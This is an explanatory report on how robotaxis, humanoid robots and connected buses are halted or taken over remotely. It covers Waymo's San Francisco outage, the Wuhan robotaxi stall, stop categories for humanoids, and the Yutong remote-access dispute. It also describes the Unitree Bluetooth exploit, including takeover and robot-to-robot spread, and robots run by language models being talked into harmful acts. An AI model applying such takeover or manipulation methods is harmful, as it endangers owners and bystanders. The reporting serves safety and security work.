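Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses onboard software to do all the driving. The software can send a query to a remote worker when a situation is unclear. These workers give advice but do not take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A worker can confirm that it is safe to cross a junction, for example, but can't steer the car across. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) notes that robotaxi operators around the world vary in how much they use remote access to monitor and control their cars.

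Waymo also has incident managers on duty around the clock and staff who talk to passengers. The company can send instructions to the whole fleet, and it had to on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco.

The power cut knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns to cross. Sometimes the car first asks a remote worker for a "confirmation check" and stands still until somebody answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

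Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that some traffic signals had failed by noon and that its cars handled them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for remote help rose far above normal, and staff took longer to answer. Waymo stopped offering rides at about 5:55 p.m. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

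A queue like this can grow suddenly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 800 cars are on the road, 40 remote staff are on duty, and each answer takes 30 seconds. If each car asks one question per hour of driving, about seven staff are busy at any moment and hardly any car has to wait. Now suppose that dark traffic signals make each car ask after every six minutes of driving. The staff can give 80 answers a minute, so each car gets one every ten minutes on average, driving for six of those minutes and standing still for four. About 320 of the 800 cars are stationary at any moment, although every car is working as designed.

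Keeping up in this example would take more than 60 staff, so the number of remote staff per car matters a great deal. According to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), city supervisors asked Waymo for its ratio at a hearing in March 2026, but the company declined to reveal it or to say when it would have enough capacity to guarantee faster responses. Outsiders therefore can't work out how large a surge its staff could handle.

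### Three cars in the wrong place

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. These stops totalled at least 53 hours, though Waymo points out that some had ordinary causes, such as congestion. In over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and workers had to retrieve the rest manually.

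SFCTA reports at least 63 such collections, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

At least three of the cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo's hotline for emergency workers was also slow to answer because of the surge in requests. City officials complained that in one case the company took almost an hour to respond. Waymo told the state commission in January that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

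Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should let it act sooner. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. Both changes should reduce the queue, but the second does so by removing some of the human checks, and it relies on Waymo's software to handle dark signals without them. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that it can, although the company has not said how many involved a remote worker.

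The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention lost connections. In a wider network failure, a car waiting for confirmation would get no answer no matter how many staff were on duty, and it might not receive an order to park either.

### Baidu's cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to the police, more than 100 cars stopped because of a "system malfunction" and nobody was injured. It was the first reported mass shutdown of robotaxis in China.

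Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone. Local media reported that others were stuck for nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions online videos of other vehicles running into the backs of stopped robotaxis.

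It isn't clear what share of Baidu's Wuhan fleet stopped, because reports differ on the fleet's size. The Los Angeles Times puts it in the hundreds, while Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts it at more than 1,000. If the larger figure is right, roughly nine in ten cars may have kept working.

The cause is also uncertain. A July 2026 column on the Chinese news site ifeng claims that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and that this triggered a rule to stop where they were. The police have not confirmed this. If the column is right, the cars behaved rather like the Predator drone that shut down its own engine near Balad. The rule would have done what its designers intended for one car, but with 100 cars stopped at once, some on a ring road, passengers were in danger and Baidu had far too few rescuers ready.

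According to the ifeng column, Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan from 1 April, and in early July most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that the national government suspended new robotaxi authorisations a few weeks after the failure. Authorisations were available again by late July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026).

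### Halting a fleet and clearing the road

Robotaxis are probably the easiest robots for a government to stop, because a regulator that issues permits knows which companies run them and can withdraw a permit, leaving the company to park the cars. The officials in RAND's exercises, by contrast, doubted that they could find out which machines were in use across the country. Regulators can also ask for better plans before an emergency. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) says Waymo supplied more information in May about keeping passengers safe during disruptions, after the commission's staff requested it.

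All this depends on the company complying and its cars not resisting. Neither Cruise nor Waymo had to overcome resistance from its cars. Central control would be less reassuring if the software ignored the order to park, or if an outsider gained control of the system that sends it.

An orderly halt also requires cars that can still drive safely. Waymo's cars could find parking places and drive back to their depots because only the traffic lights and the queue for remote staff had failed. If a company halts a fleet because the driving software is faulty, it may not want the cars to drive anywhere, and stopping them at once will leave many in traffic lanes.

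Clearing those lanes takes much longer than ordering the cars to stop. If a company had ten recovery teams and each needed 30 minutes per car, clearing 100 cars would take five hours and clearing 829 would take more than 41. Sending the order takes about the same time for either number. Robotaxis that share software and a network can fail by the hundred at the same moment, while human drivers rarely break down or make mistakes in such numbers at once. An earthquake or a large fire could cause such a failure just when ambulances need the roads. Axios also raises the concern that hundreds of cars could freeze in a natural disaster.

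Making each car less dependent on its remote connection would help. The ifeng column describes a draft national standard, completed in June, that would require Chinese self-driving systems to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote help on their own. A car that met the standard could leave the ring road before parking, but it would also keep driving for a while after somebody cut its connection, as drones with onboard guidance do in Ukraine. That is a reasonable trade-off for a taxi if its software can be trusted to choose where to stop, but the Cruise car's software made it pull over while a woman was underneath the car.

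## Emergency stops on humanoid robots

A humanoid robot that balances on two legs uses power to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall over. This makes it harder to stop safely than a welding arm in a car factory, which is about as easy to stop as a robot can be. The arm is bolted down inside a fence, the workers know where its stop button is, and unlike a robotaxi it doesn't block anyone's way when it stops. Humanoid robots need a stop button at least as much as the arm does, because some already perform within reach of children.

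### The button on a factory arm

The emergency stop button on an industrial robot arm works without the computer that steers the arm. When a worker presses it, contacts open in a separate safety circuit and cut power to the motors. The circuit normally has two channels, so one jammed contact can't keep the power on. Electricity holds the brakes in the joints open, and springs close them when the power is cut. A bug in the steering program, or an attacker who has taken it over, shouldn't be able to keep the arm moving. The gate in the fence around the arm often has a switch on the same circuit, so opening it also stops the arm.

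The steering software also has stop commands, but engineers keep them separate from the emergency stop. Agilent's guide *Stopping the robot in an emergency* describes a laboratory robot whose operators pause or end a run with software commands. When something goes wrong, they use a separate emergency-stop pendant, a small wired control.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

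| Category | What happens | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | Yes |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop under power, then the motors lose power | Yes |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and the motors keep their power | No |

Category 0 needs little more than the switch and the brakes to work. Category 1 is gentler on a fast, heavy arm because the motors help slow it down, and a timer can cut the power if they don't. Category 2 suits ordinary pauses but can't serve as an emergency stop, because a fault could set the arm moving again while somebody is leaning over it. Robot standards allow it for some automatic stops, such as when a person steps into a marked zone, but only if a safety function monitors the arm and cuts the power if it moves. The last resort is always to cut the power, which leaves an arm with good brakes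 in a safe state.

Outside laboratories can test a system like this. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing body, had certified its MR-1, a fast arm that needs no fence because it detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed. The company says all the arm's safety features meet "performance level d". Under ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines these levels, a safety function at level d has less than a one-in-a-million chance per hour of failing dangerously, meaning it would not work when needed. At that limit, one arm running continuously would have such a failure about every 114 years on average, and a thousand arms would have one about every six weeks. A failure would hurt someone only if it coincided with an emergency.

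### What happens when a two-legged robot loses power

Some humanoid robots now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. In the report, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

A rough calculation shows why engineers worry about a humanoid robot falling. If a 90 kg robot, 1.7 m tall, tips over from its feet like a rigid rod, the fall releases about 750 joules and the head hits the ground at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). The robot could fall in any direction, so anybody within 1.7 m is at risk, and that distance grows if the robot is holding something.

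None of the three stop categories suits a humanoid robot well. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, and the robot falls. Brakes in its joints may not prevent this, because a robot that locks up in mid-stride can topple. A category 1 stop could let it kneel or sit before the power goes off, but its balance software, sensors, leg motors and battery all have to work for the second or two this takes. If one of them is the reason for the stop, the robot may fall anyway. A category 2 stop would keep it standing, but its motors would stay powered and under the control of software that may be faulty.

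The designer therefore has to choose between trusting the software a little longer and letting the robot fall. The better choice depends on the robot's size and what it is doing. Unitree's G1, a Chinese humanoid common at public shows, weighs about 35 kg and stands about 1.3 m tall. By the same calculation, its fall releases about 220 joules, less than a third as much. If a G1 is kicking near a child, letting it fall is probably the lesser danger. If a 90 kg robot is on a staircase above people, it would be worth trying to make it kneel first.

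### Kneeling, collapsing and wheels

Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, has robots at work in a car-parts factory, but according to the Journal's report they work inside a Plexiglas cage. Fencing robots off is an old method that works, but the company now wants its robots to share space with people. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September. Its sensors look for people, and depending on what they detect, the robot moves out of the way, stands still or sits down. Sitting down early is sensible because the robot gets close to the floor while it can still balance, but it won't help if the sensors miss the person or a leg fails before the robot has sat down.

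Neura Robotics, a German company, has tried to deal with the leg failure itself. Its founder, David Reger, told the Journal that if a knee joint stops responding, the company's 176-pound 4NE1 first tries to recover its balance. If that fails, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. If the whole robot lands within half a metre of where it stood, the danger area shrinks from about 9 square metres to less than one. But the robot has to control its collapse with whatever still works, so a total loss of power is harder to handle than one failed knee.

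Wheels largely remove the risk that a robot will fall when it is stopped. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, which keeps the weight low, and its co-founder says they will not fall. Pepper, an older humanoid on wheels, can have a simple stop button. Aldebaran's *PEPPER* says that pushing the button, even through the robot's soft cover, stops the robot immediately, and recommends it for "unexpected physical behaviour". But a wheeled robot can't climb stairs or step over a cable, which is much of the reason for building legs. Cobot's wheeled robots for hospitals and factories also move at walking speed and have a modest grip, which limits the harm they can do before anybody stops them.

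Other companies sell equipment that determines when a robot should stop. Fort Robotics combines data from several sensors, which can include cameras mounted around the workplace, so a robot could be alerted to a person behind a shelf, out of view of its own cameras. Nvidia has announced a safety system that interprets sensor data and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. Amit Goel, a senior director at Nvidia who works on robotics, told the Journal that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" have to communicate often.

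This differs from the factory arm, whose safety circuit people trust partly because it is simple and receives no input from the steering computer. A humanoid may need the closer connection, since a safety system has to detect that the robot is on one foot before it can select a way to stop. But a safety computer that interprets camera images can go wrong in many more ways than a pair of electrical contacts, and it exchanges information with the computer it may have to override. It is also harder to test, because a laboratory can press a button ten thousand times but can't show a camera every person in every pose and light.

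So far, most of the evidence for these designs comes from the companies selling them. Reger gives no figure for how often the 4NE1 lands where he says it will, and Tangermann describes Digit 5 kneeling in a promotional video. The Mantis arm is certified, but it can't fall over, so its certificate doesn't cover that risk.

### The standard due in 2028

ISO is developing a common safety standard for such robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1). It will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the American trade association A3, explained in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, so ISO chose to group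 robots by whether they can fall over when the power fails.

According to the proposal for the new standard, which the British trade body MTA has posted, existing standards leave a gap because the rules for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around, the rules for driverless trucks exclude balancing machines, and the rules for service robots don't cover factories.

ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries have joined. By June 2026 they had a committee draft, an early version that national bodies comment on. Franklin expects publication around May 2028. Novanta, a company in the working group, dates the start to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which also suggests mid-2028. A second part, on installing such robots safely in a workplace, will follow separately. Standards of this kind are voluntary, though Franklin argues that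 customers and regulators effectively enforce them by asking for certificates.

China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to make over 100,000 in the full year, according to an official quoted in Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). Even if output then stayed at 100,000 a year, Chinese companies would make well over 200,000 humanoids between the start of 2026 and May 2028.

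The standard's scope may matter more than its date. It covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. The humanoids that hurt or frightened people in 2026 were in a restaurant, a shopping centre and an amusement park, and staff sometimes steered them remotely. ISO refers makers of non-industrial robots to other standards, such as the one for service robots.

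### A restaurant in Cupertino

In early 2026 a humanoid robot was dancing for customers at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, when its arms began hitting a table. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* describes chopsticks and condiments flying while staff struggled to hold the robot. The American Bazaar reports that it was apparently an AgiBot X2 and that three servers pulled it away by a strap on its neck.

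The robot was probably doing what someone had told it to do. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) reports that a restaurant employee told The Mercury News that someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance. Haidilao denied that the robot had malfunctioned and said it was performing preprogrammed movements in a "closer than usual environment". Boran, in *The robot didn’t go rogue*, adds the company's explanation that staff had moved it nearer the diners at a customer's request. These accounts are compatible, since the wrong dance in too small a space would produce what the video shows without a software fault. Haidilao has an interest in denying a malfunction, but the employee's account also reflects badly on the restaurant.

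The restaurant staff had trouble stopping the robot, even though everyone in the room could see the problem. It kept marching in place while they held it and, according to ThePrint's *A robot went rogue at a Chinese food restaurant in California*, tried to switch it off with a remote control. The American Bazaar suggests that the robot may have had a kill switch that the staff did not know how to use, while Boran thinks it lacked a reliable hard stop.

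KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* reports that staff deactivated the robot and it froze in the middle of a move. A two-legged robot usually sags when it loses all power, so staff may have stopped the dance while the motors stayed on, as in a category 2 stop. But people were holding the robot up, so the video doesn't show whether the motors still had power.

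### Kicks and a slap at Chinese shows

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, China, kicked a boy in the stomach, but did not seriously hurt him. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1, notes the lack of clear barriers, and says the exact cause has not been established. The boy's mother complained that staff were slow to react, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. Koha, a Kosovan news site and a weak source for events in Xinjiang, reports that the performance stopped afterwards. None of these accounts explains how the robot was stopped.

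An emergency stop would probably not have prevented that kick. If an operator needs half a second to see the danger and press a button, a foot moving at 5 metres per second travels 2.5 metres in that time, much more than the length of the robot's leg. Only distance or a barrier would have prevented the first kick, though an emergency stop can prevent the next one.

The barrier also has to be far enough from the robot. In Shaanxi province on 21 March, a dancing robot inside a cordon hit a boy in the face with its outstretched arm. NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026) reports that handlers pulled the robot back at once, but it continued its routine in the middle of the ring. Moving it was apparently easier than stopping it, and that may have been enough, since it could no longer reach the children.

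The humanoid makers whom the Journal interviewed said they knew of nobody who had been seriously hurt, but in August 2026 Chinese media reported that a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang had kicked a five-year-old girl in the face the previous November. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026). A full-time employee of the company that ran the show was holding the remote control, and the museum said this operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. The Yangcheng Evening News reports that staff were testing and rehearsing with the robot, a Unitree model, for a show that had not yet opened to the public. The family has since reached a settlement, and the museum still puts on robot shows.

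In this case the person best placed to stop the robot had caused the kick, so a better switch would have changed little. The same is partly true in Cupertino. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026), a report by the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), attributes a run of such injuries to weak training and missing barriers. In February, a humanoid left its planned path in a Chengdu shopping centre and knocked over an elderly person. Huang Nan, who manages operations at an amusement park, told the magazine that anyone who can afford a robot can go into the business. His own park trains all its staff, clears people away before large movements and has an operator and a safety officer at each show, but no common standard requires this. Another person in the trade said that whether an operator can trigger the emergency stop quickly often depends on experience.

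### Satyress's instructions for disabling its robot

Satyress, a two-person start-up in California, has done more than most companies to tell strangers how to stop its robot. The robot, Threehalves, is shaped like a centaur with horns. It is just under 7 feet tall, currently weighs 240 pounds, and is intended for forestry and disaster work with tools such as a chainsaw. An operator within sight of the robot will steer it with a joystick.

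The Debrief's *It's Obviously Quite Over the Top* explains that air pressure from reservoirs in the robot's chest and on its back keeps pin locks out of the joints. If the pressure drops, the pins lock every joint and the robot can't move. Lorries similarly use air pressure to hold their spring brakes off. A bystander could release the air by stabbing or shooting a reservoir, and the company's website shows people where to aim. The robot also has an ordinary emergency-stop button on its stomach, but this would be awkward to reach if the robot were holding a chainsaw.

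A company representative told The Debrief that no software or control system "can be guaranteed to never have any kind of control issue". The joint locks, like the emergency-stop circuit on a factory arm, are meant to work even when the software fails. They suit Threehalves because it has four legs and a good chance of staying upright when its joints lock. The same locks could make a walking humanoid fall over.

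Satyress also limits where the robot can go. The horns slow it down in an ordinary doorway, and larger ones would stop it from getting through, according to ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026). A person could escape by going indoors, without having to find a switch.

The design lets anyone disable the robot, including vandals and people who dislike it. A shot that misses could hit a worker, and firing at a robot may be illegal even when it is malfunctioning. Locking the joints wouldn't by itself turn off a petrol chainsaw the robot was holding. Threehalves offers a useful idea for stopping robots but no evidence yet that it works, because nobody has tried it on a complete robot. The founder told FOX Weather's *Meet Threehalves* that his robot was half built, and a commercial version is more than two years away.

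### Robots that nobody is standing next to

An emergency stop button on the robot is useless if the only person in the house is asleep upstairs. Even someone in the same room has to come within reach of the robot's arms to press it, and may hesitate to press it, as people have in experiments.

A wireless stop button lets the operator keep a distance, but its designers must decide what happens when the signal fails. *Releasing the emergency stop*, a University of Hertfordshire guide to a robot in the university's research house, describes a robot that makes an emergency stop when it loses its connection to the wireless button. This is the cautious choice, since a jammed or broken button can't leave the robot running. But a two-legged robot would kneel or fall each time it lost the signal. If each of 1,000 humanoids lost its signal once a month, this would happen about 33 times a day without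 an emergency, and owners would be tempted to disable the feature.

The same guide warns that the robot's navigation goal may still be set after the reset, in which case the robot immediately tries to reach it. Pressing the button stops the motion but doesn't clear the goal, so somebody has to do that separately.

An emergency stop button is much less useful when many robots must be stopped, especially if they are spread out. Suppose a software update makes 1,000 humanoids unsafe. If they work in 50 warehouses, 20 to a building, and one worker in each building needs two minutes per robot, all 1,000 will be off in 40 minutes. If the same robots are in 1,000 homes whose owners are away or can't find the button, 20 technicians who each make eight visits a day will need more than six days.

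A command over the network could reach all 1,000 robots in seconds. But the software on each robot has to carry out the command, and on a two-legged robot it also has to lower the machine safely into a kneel. If 1 per cent fail to kneel properly, ten robots fall over, possibly onto people nearby. The command also needs much better protection from intruders than a red button does. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most concentrate on physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity.

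## Unitree robots and Yutong buses: who can reach a machine over its network

If an owner can stop a thousand robots over a network, anyone else who gains access to the same connection may be able to stop them too, or make them do something worse. In 2025, security researchers found that strangers could take over several models of Unitree robot from nearby. The same year, a Norwegian transport operator found that Yutong, the Chinese maker of some of its buses, had remote access to them and could in theory use it to stop them. Neither the researchers nor the operator reported that anyone had misused this access.

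### A flaw that could pass from robot to robot

The Unitree flaw let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of a robot's computer. It affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid H1 and G1. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed it on 20 September 2025. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from a group of security researchers, also credits Konstantin Severov. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knows of.

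The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot, but Makris explained that an intruder could also copy data from it and secretly block software updates. Blocking updates would make the robot much harder to recover, because makers normally use them to fix flaws. Somebody would have to go to the robot and restore its software by hand.

The researchers also warned that an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots nearby and infect them without human help. AHA! describes a scenario in which police send a robot into a hostage situation, and the hostage-taker takes it over and walks it back towards other robots. An attack over short-range radio could then spread as far as the robot could walk. The scenario is not very far-fetched, since police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2. Makris says he tried to warn them and they ignored him.

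None of these accounts describes an infection spreading among robots in use, so the takeover of a single robot is much better established than spread from robot to robot. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that real-world spread would depend on how owners set up and update their robots.

The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025, and on 20 July the company indicated that a fix might take years. It then stopped replying, so they published their findings. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes for the security problems users had found and would release them soon. AHA! confirmed on 7 October, nearly five months after the first contact, that recent updates did not fix this flaw.

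In the meantime, owners had to protect themselves. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised them to turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks, adding that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real". He had also found that Unitree robots sent data to servers in China without their owners being notified, possibly including sound, images and information about the robots' surroundings. His company earns its money from robot security, but other researchers can check such findings on robots they buy.

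An intruder may not need a software flaw. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes how researchers have talked robots run by language models into harmful acts. Barez wants robots to have a physical emergency brake that works when the AI fails. Like the emergency stop on a factory arm, such a brake could also stop a machine that an intruder had taken over.

### Two buses inside a mountain

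Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested two of its buses in August 2025, before anything had gone wrong. It took them into a mine at Sandvika, where the rock blocked outside radio signals. One was a new Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL.

The VDL bus could not receive software over the air, so any change required a physical connection. The Yutong bus could, through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. This connection reached the control system for the battery and power supply, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. It did not report that Yutong or its own testers had actually shut down a bus remotely. Norway has about 850 Yutong buses, according to electrive's *Cybersecurity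 gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025).

Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible". Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company's explanation that the bus's communications unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. Yutong also said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions.

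Part of this reply doesn't address Ruter's point, because someone with access to the power supply could immobilise an electric bus by cutting off its battery power, without touching the steering or brakes. The claim about propulsion is harder to reconcile with what Ruter found. Ruter examined a bus, so its account is stronger evidence than a statement from a company with exports to protect. But it would have been stronger still if the testers had stopped the bus through the mobile connection.

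Outsiders other than Yutong may also have been able to reach its buses. Experts found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software update platform that Yutong uses, which could have let an intruder reach several manufacturers' vehicles at once. The platform's provider has since fixed them.

Ruter did not have to scrap its Yutong buses because it could easily isolate them. Their critical systems had only one route to the outside world. Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security* (2026) reports that by June 2026 it had introduced a way to monitor signals and delay them before they reach the bus. Ruter therefore has a chance to block an update it doesn't trust, although its staff might not recognise a harmful instruction in a large update. Ruter expects the next generation of buses to be harder to secure because their systems will be more closely connected.

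The two accounts also differ about the cameras. According to the first, they were not connected to the internet. The later one, by contrast, has them transmitting images over the internet through equipment added afterwards, but only to the operators. An operator apparently had trouble giving a simple account of what its buses transmitted, even after taking one into a mountain to study it.

### What other authorities did

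Denmark had 469 Chinese-made buses, 262 of them Yutongs, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. Movia, the country's largest public transport company, opened an inquiry. Its chief operating officer, Jeppe Gaard, pointed out that any electric bus or car whose software is online could in principle be deactivated remotely (Thubron, 2025, *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*).

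In September 2026 Movia released a review by the consultancy EY. EY found no documented reason to single out Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk, and Yutong's documents fully met its criteria for software updates. But EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) notes that EY relied on questionnaires and documents and tested no buses. The review therefore can't settle the disagreement between Ruter and Yutong. Movia plans to ask for clearer contract terms on remote access. It had earlier estimated that choosing European-made buses instead would cost an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year.

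Britain's inquiry began in November 2025. RSIS says it ended on 3 January 2026, concluding that remote disabling was technically possible but that there was no evidence of sabotage. The government did not confirm this at the time. On 26 March, in the written parliamentary answer *Buses* (2026), transport minister Simon Lightwood still refused to disclose any information until Parliament's Transport Committee had received an update.

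Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises a letter that the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, sent to the committee on 22 May. According to the summary, Yutong made just over 600 of England's roughly 30,000 buses, and these get software updates in workshops or garages rather than remotely. If that is right, Yutong's buses receive updates differently in different countries, and a buyer may be able to refuse remote updates. The English buses could still have a mobile connection for diagnostics.

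Singapore's transport ministry said in January 2026 that manufacturers had assured it existing electric public buses could not receive remote commands. Independent technical assessments were also under way.

Norway's transport ministry said in *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (August 2026) that the weaknesses could affect modern buses of every kind, from any country. It thought Chinese actors were unlikely to launch direct cyberattacks on Chinese vehicle brands. One plausible reason is that a single deliberate shutdown would probably ruin Yutong's export business, which sold 17,149 buses in 2025. But sales would matter less to a government at war, and the ministry expects the risk to rise if political relations worsen.

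The ministry proposed guidance to make public buyers less dependent on a few suppliers or countries, and a possible security exemption from the rule that city buses must be zero-emission, but it did not propose a ban.

### One connection, several possible uses

An update replaces some of the software that controls a machine, so anyone who can send one may be able to change anything the software controls. To block updates from strangers, makers commonly sign each update with a secret digital key, and the machine installs it only if the signature is valid. A valid signature shows that the sender had the key, but it doesn't show that the update is safe.

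The maker can therefore use the same connection as a kill switch, by sending an update that stops the machine from starting, or for spying, by sending one that uploads sound from the microphones. Anyone who steals the key or breaks into the service that distributes updates can do the same, and may also be able to control the machine's movements. A government may be able to order the company to use its key.

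John Deere, the American maker of farm machinery, used such a connection to shut down combine harvesters that Russian forces had stolen in Ukraine and moved to Chechnya. Kollektivtrafikkforeningen (2025), Norway's public transport association, describes the case in a letter about bus security, citing the country's National Security Authority. The harvesters' owners presumably welcomed the shutdown, but technically it was what Ruter worries about, a foreign manufacturer disabling vehicles during a conflict.

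In 2026 the security firm Fortify Labs simulated a manufacturer's access to a BYD Shark 6, a Chinese pickup truck, for the Australian television programme Four Corners. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) stresses that the firm owned the vehicle and assumed it had the manufacturer's access, so the simulation does not show how easily a stranger could get in. BYD objected that a "hacker" had tapped into the vehicle's wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring As Aussie Documentary Slammed* (2026). If the effects depended on that tap, the simulation is also weak evidence of what BYD could do over the air.

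### Always connected, connected for updates, or never connected

An owner can limit these dangers by connecting a machine less often, but this also makes it harder to recall.

| Connection | Resistance to takeover | Ease of recall |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | Weakest, because an intruder can try at any time and from any distance | A stop command or a fix can reach every machine quickly, if the machine still obeys |
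| Only for updates | Better against intruders who look for machines online, but a harmful update still gets in | Each machine keeps running until it next connects |
| Never | Strongest, because an intruder has to get to the machine or tamper with it before delivery | Somebody has to visit every machine |

Waymo could order its cars in San Francisco to park because they were always connected. A machine that connects for one hour every 30 days is online only about 0.14 per cent of the time, so an intruder who tries at a random moment will almost always find it offline. But if the intruder controls the update service, they can wait and reach the machine when it next connects.

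Suppose 850 buses each connect once every 30 days, with connections spread evenly over the month. Three days after a harmful update goes out, 85 buses will have it, and an operator who notices the problem then can still protect the other 765. But if the update is an urgent fix, those 765 buses will still be running the faulty software. The delay holds up good and bad updates equally unless somebody can tell them apart, so Ruter wants to examine updates while it holds them back.

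Buses are easier to update by hand than household robots because they return to depots. Ten technicians who each update eight buses a day would finish all 850 in 11 days. A bus operator can therefore give up remote updates much more easily than a company with robots in thousands of homes.

It is less clear whether a modern bus can run over time without any network connection. In May 2026 the Norwegian ministry asked the national roads agency to find out, and to determine what the consequences would be, by 1 February 2027 (*Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18*, 2026).

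A machine counts as "never connected" only if its short-range radios are also off. Someone nearby could still take over a Unitree robot that had no internet access if its Bluetooth was on.

Isolation also does not protect an owner from instructions already inside the machine. Money.bg's *Yutong, които продават автобуси и в България, могат да блокират дистанционно возилата* describes trains made by the Polish company Newag that stopped working after visits to a competitor's workshop. Polish hackers found undocumented remote access in the trains' systems, along with a mechanism for simulating faults after a train had stood in certain places. Newag has denied sabotaging the trains. A train with such a trigger could stop without a signal from its maker.

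An always-connected machine would be safer if its stop command and its updates used separate keys. Someone who stole the stop key could then halt the machine but not steer it or install new software. A false stop would usually be a nuisance for a household robot that can stop safely, but an attacker might target a bus solely to stop it.

### Many bodies with the same flaw

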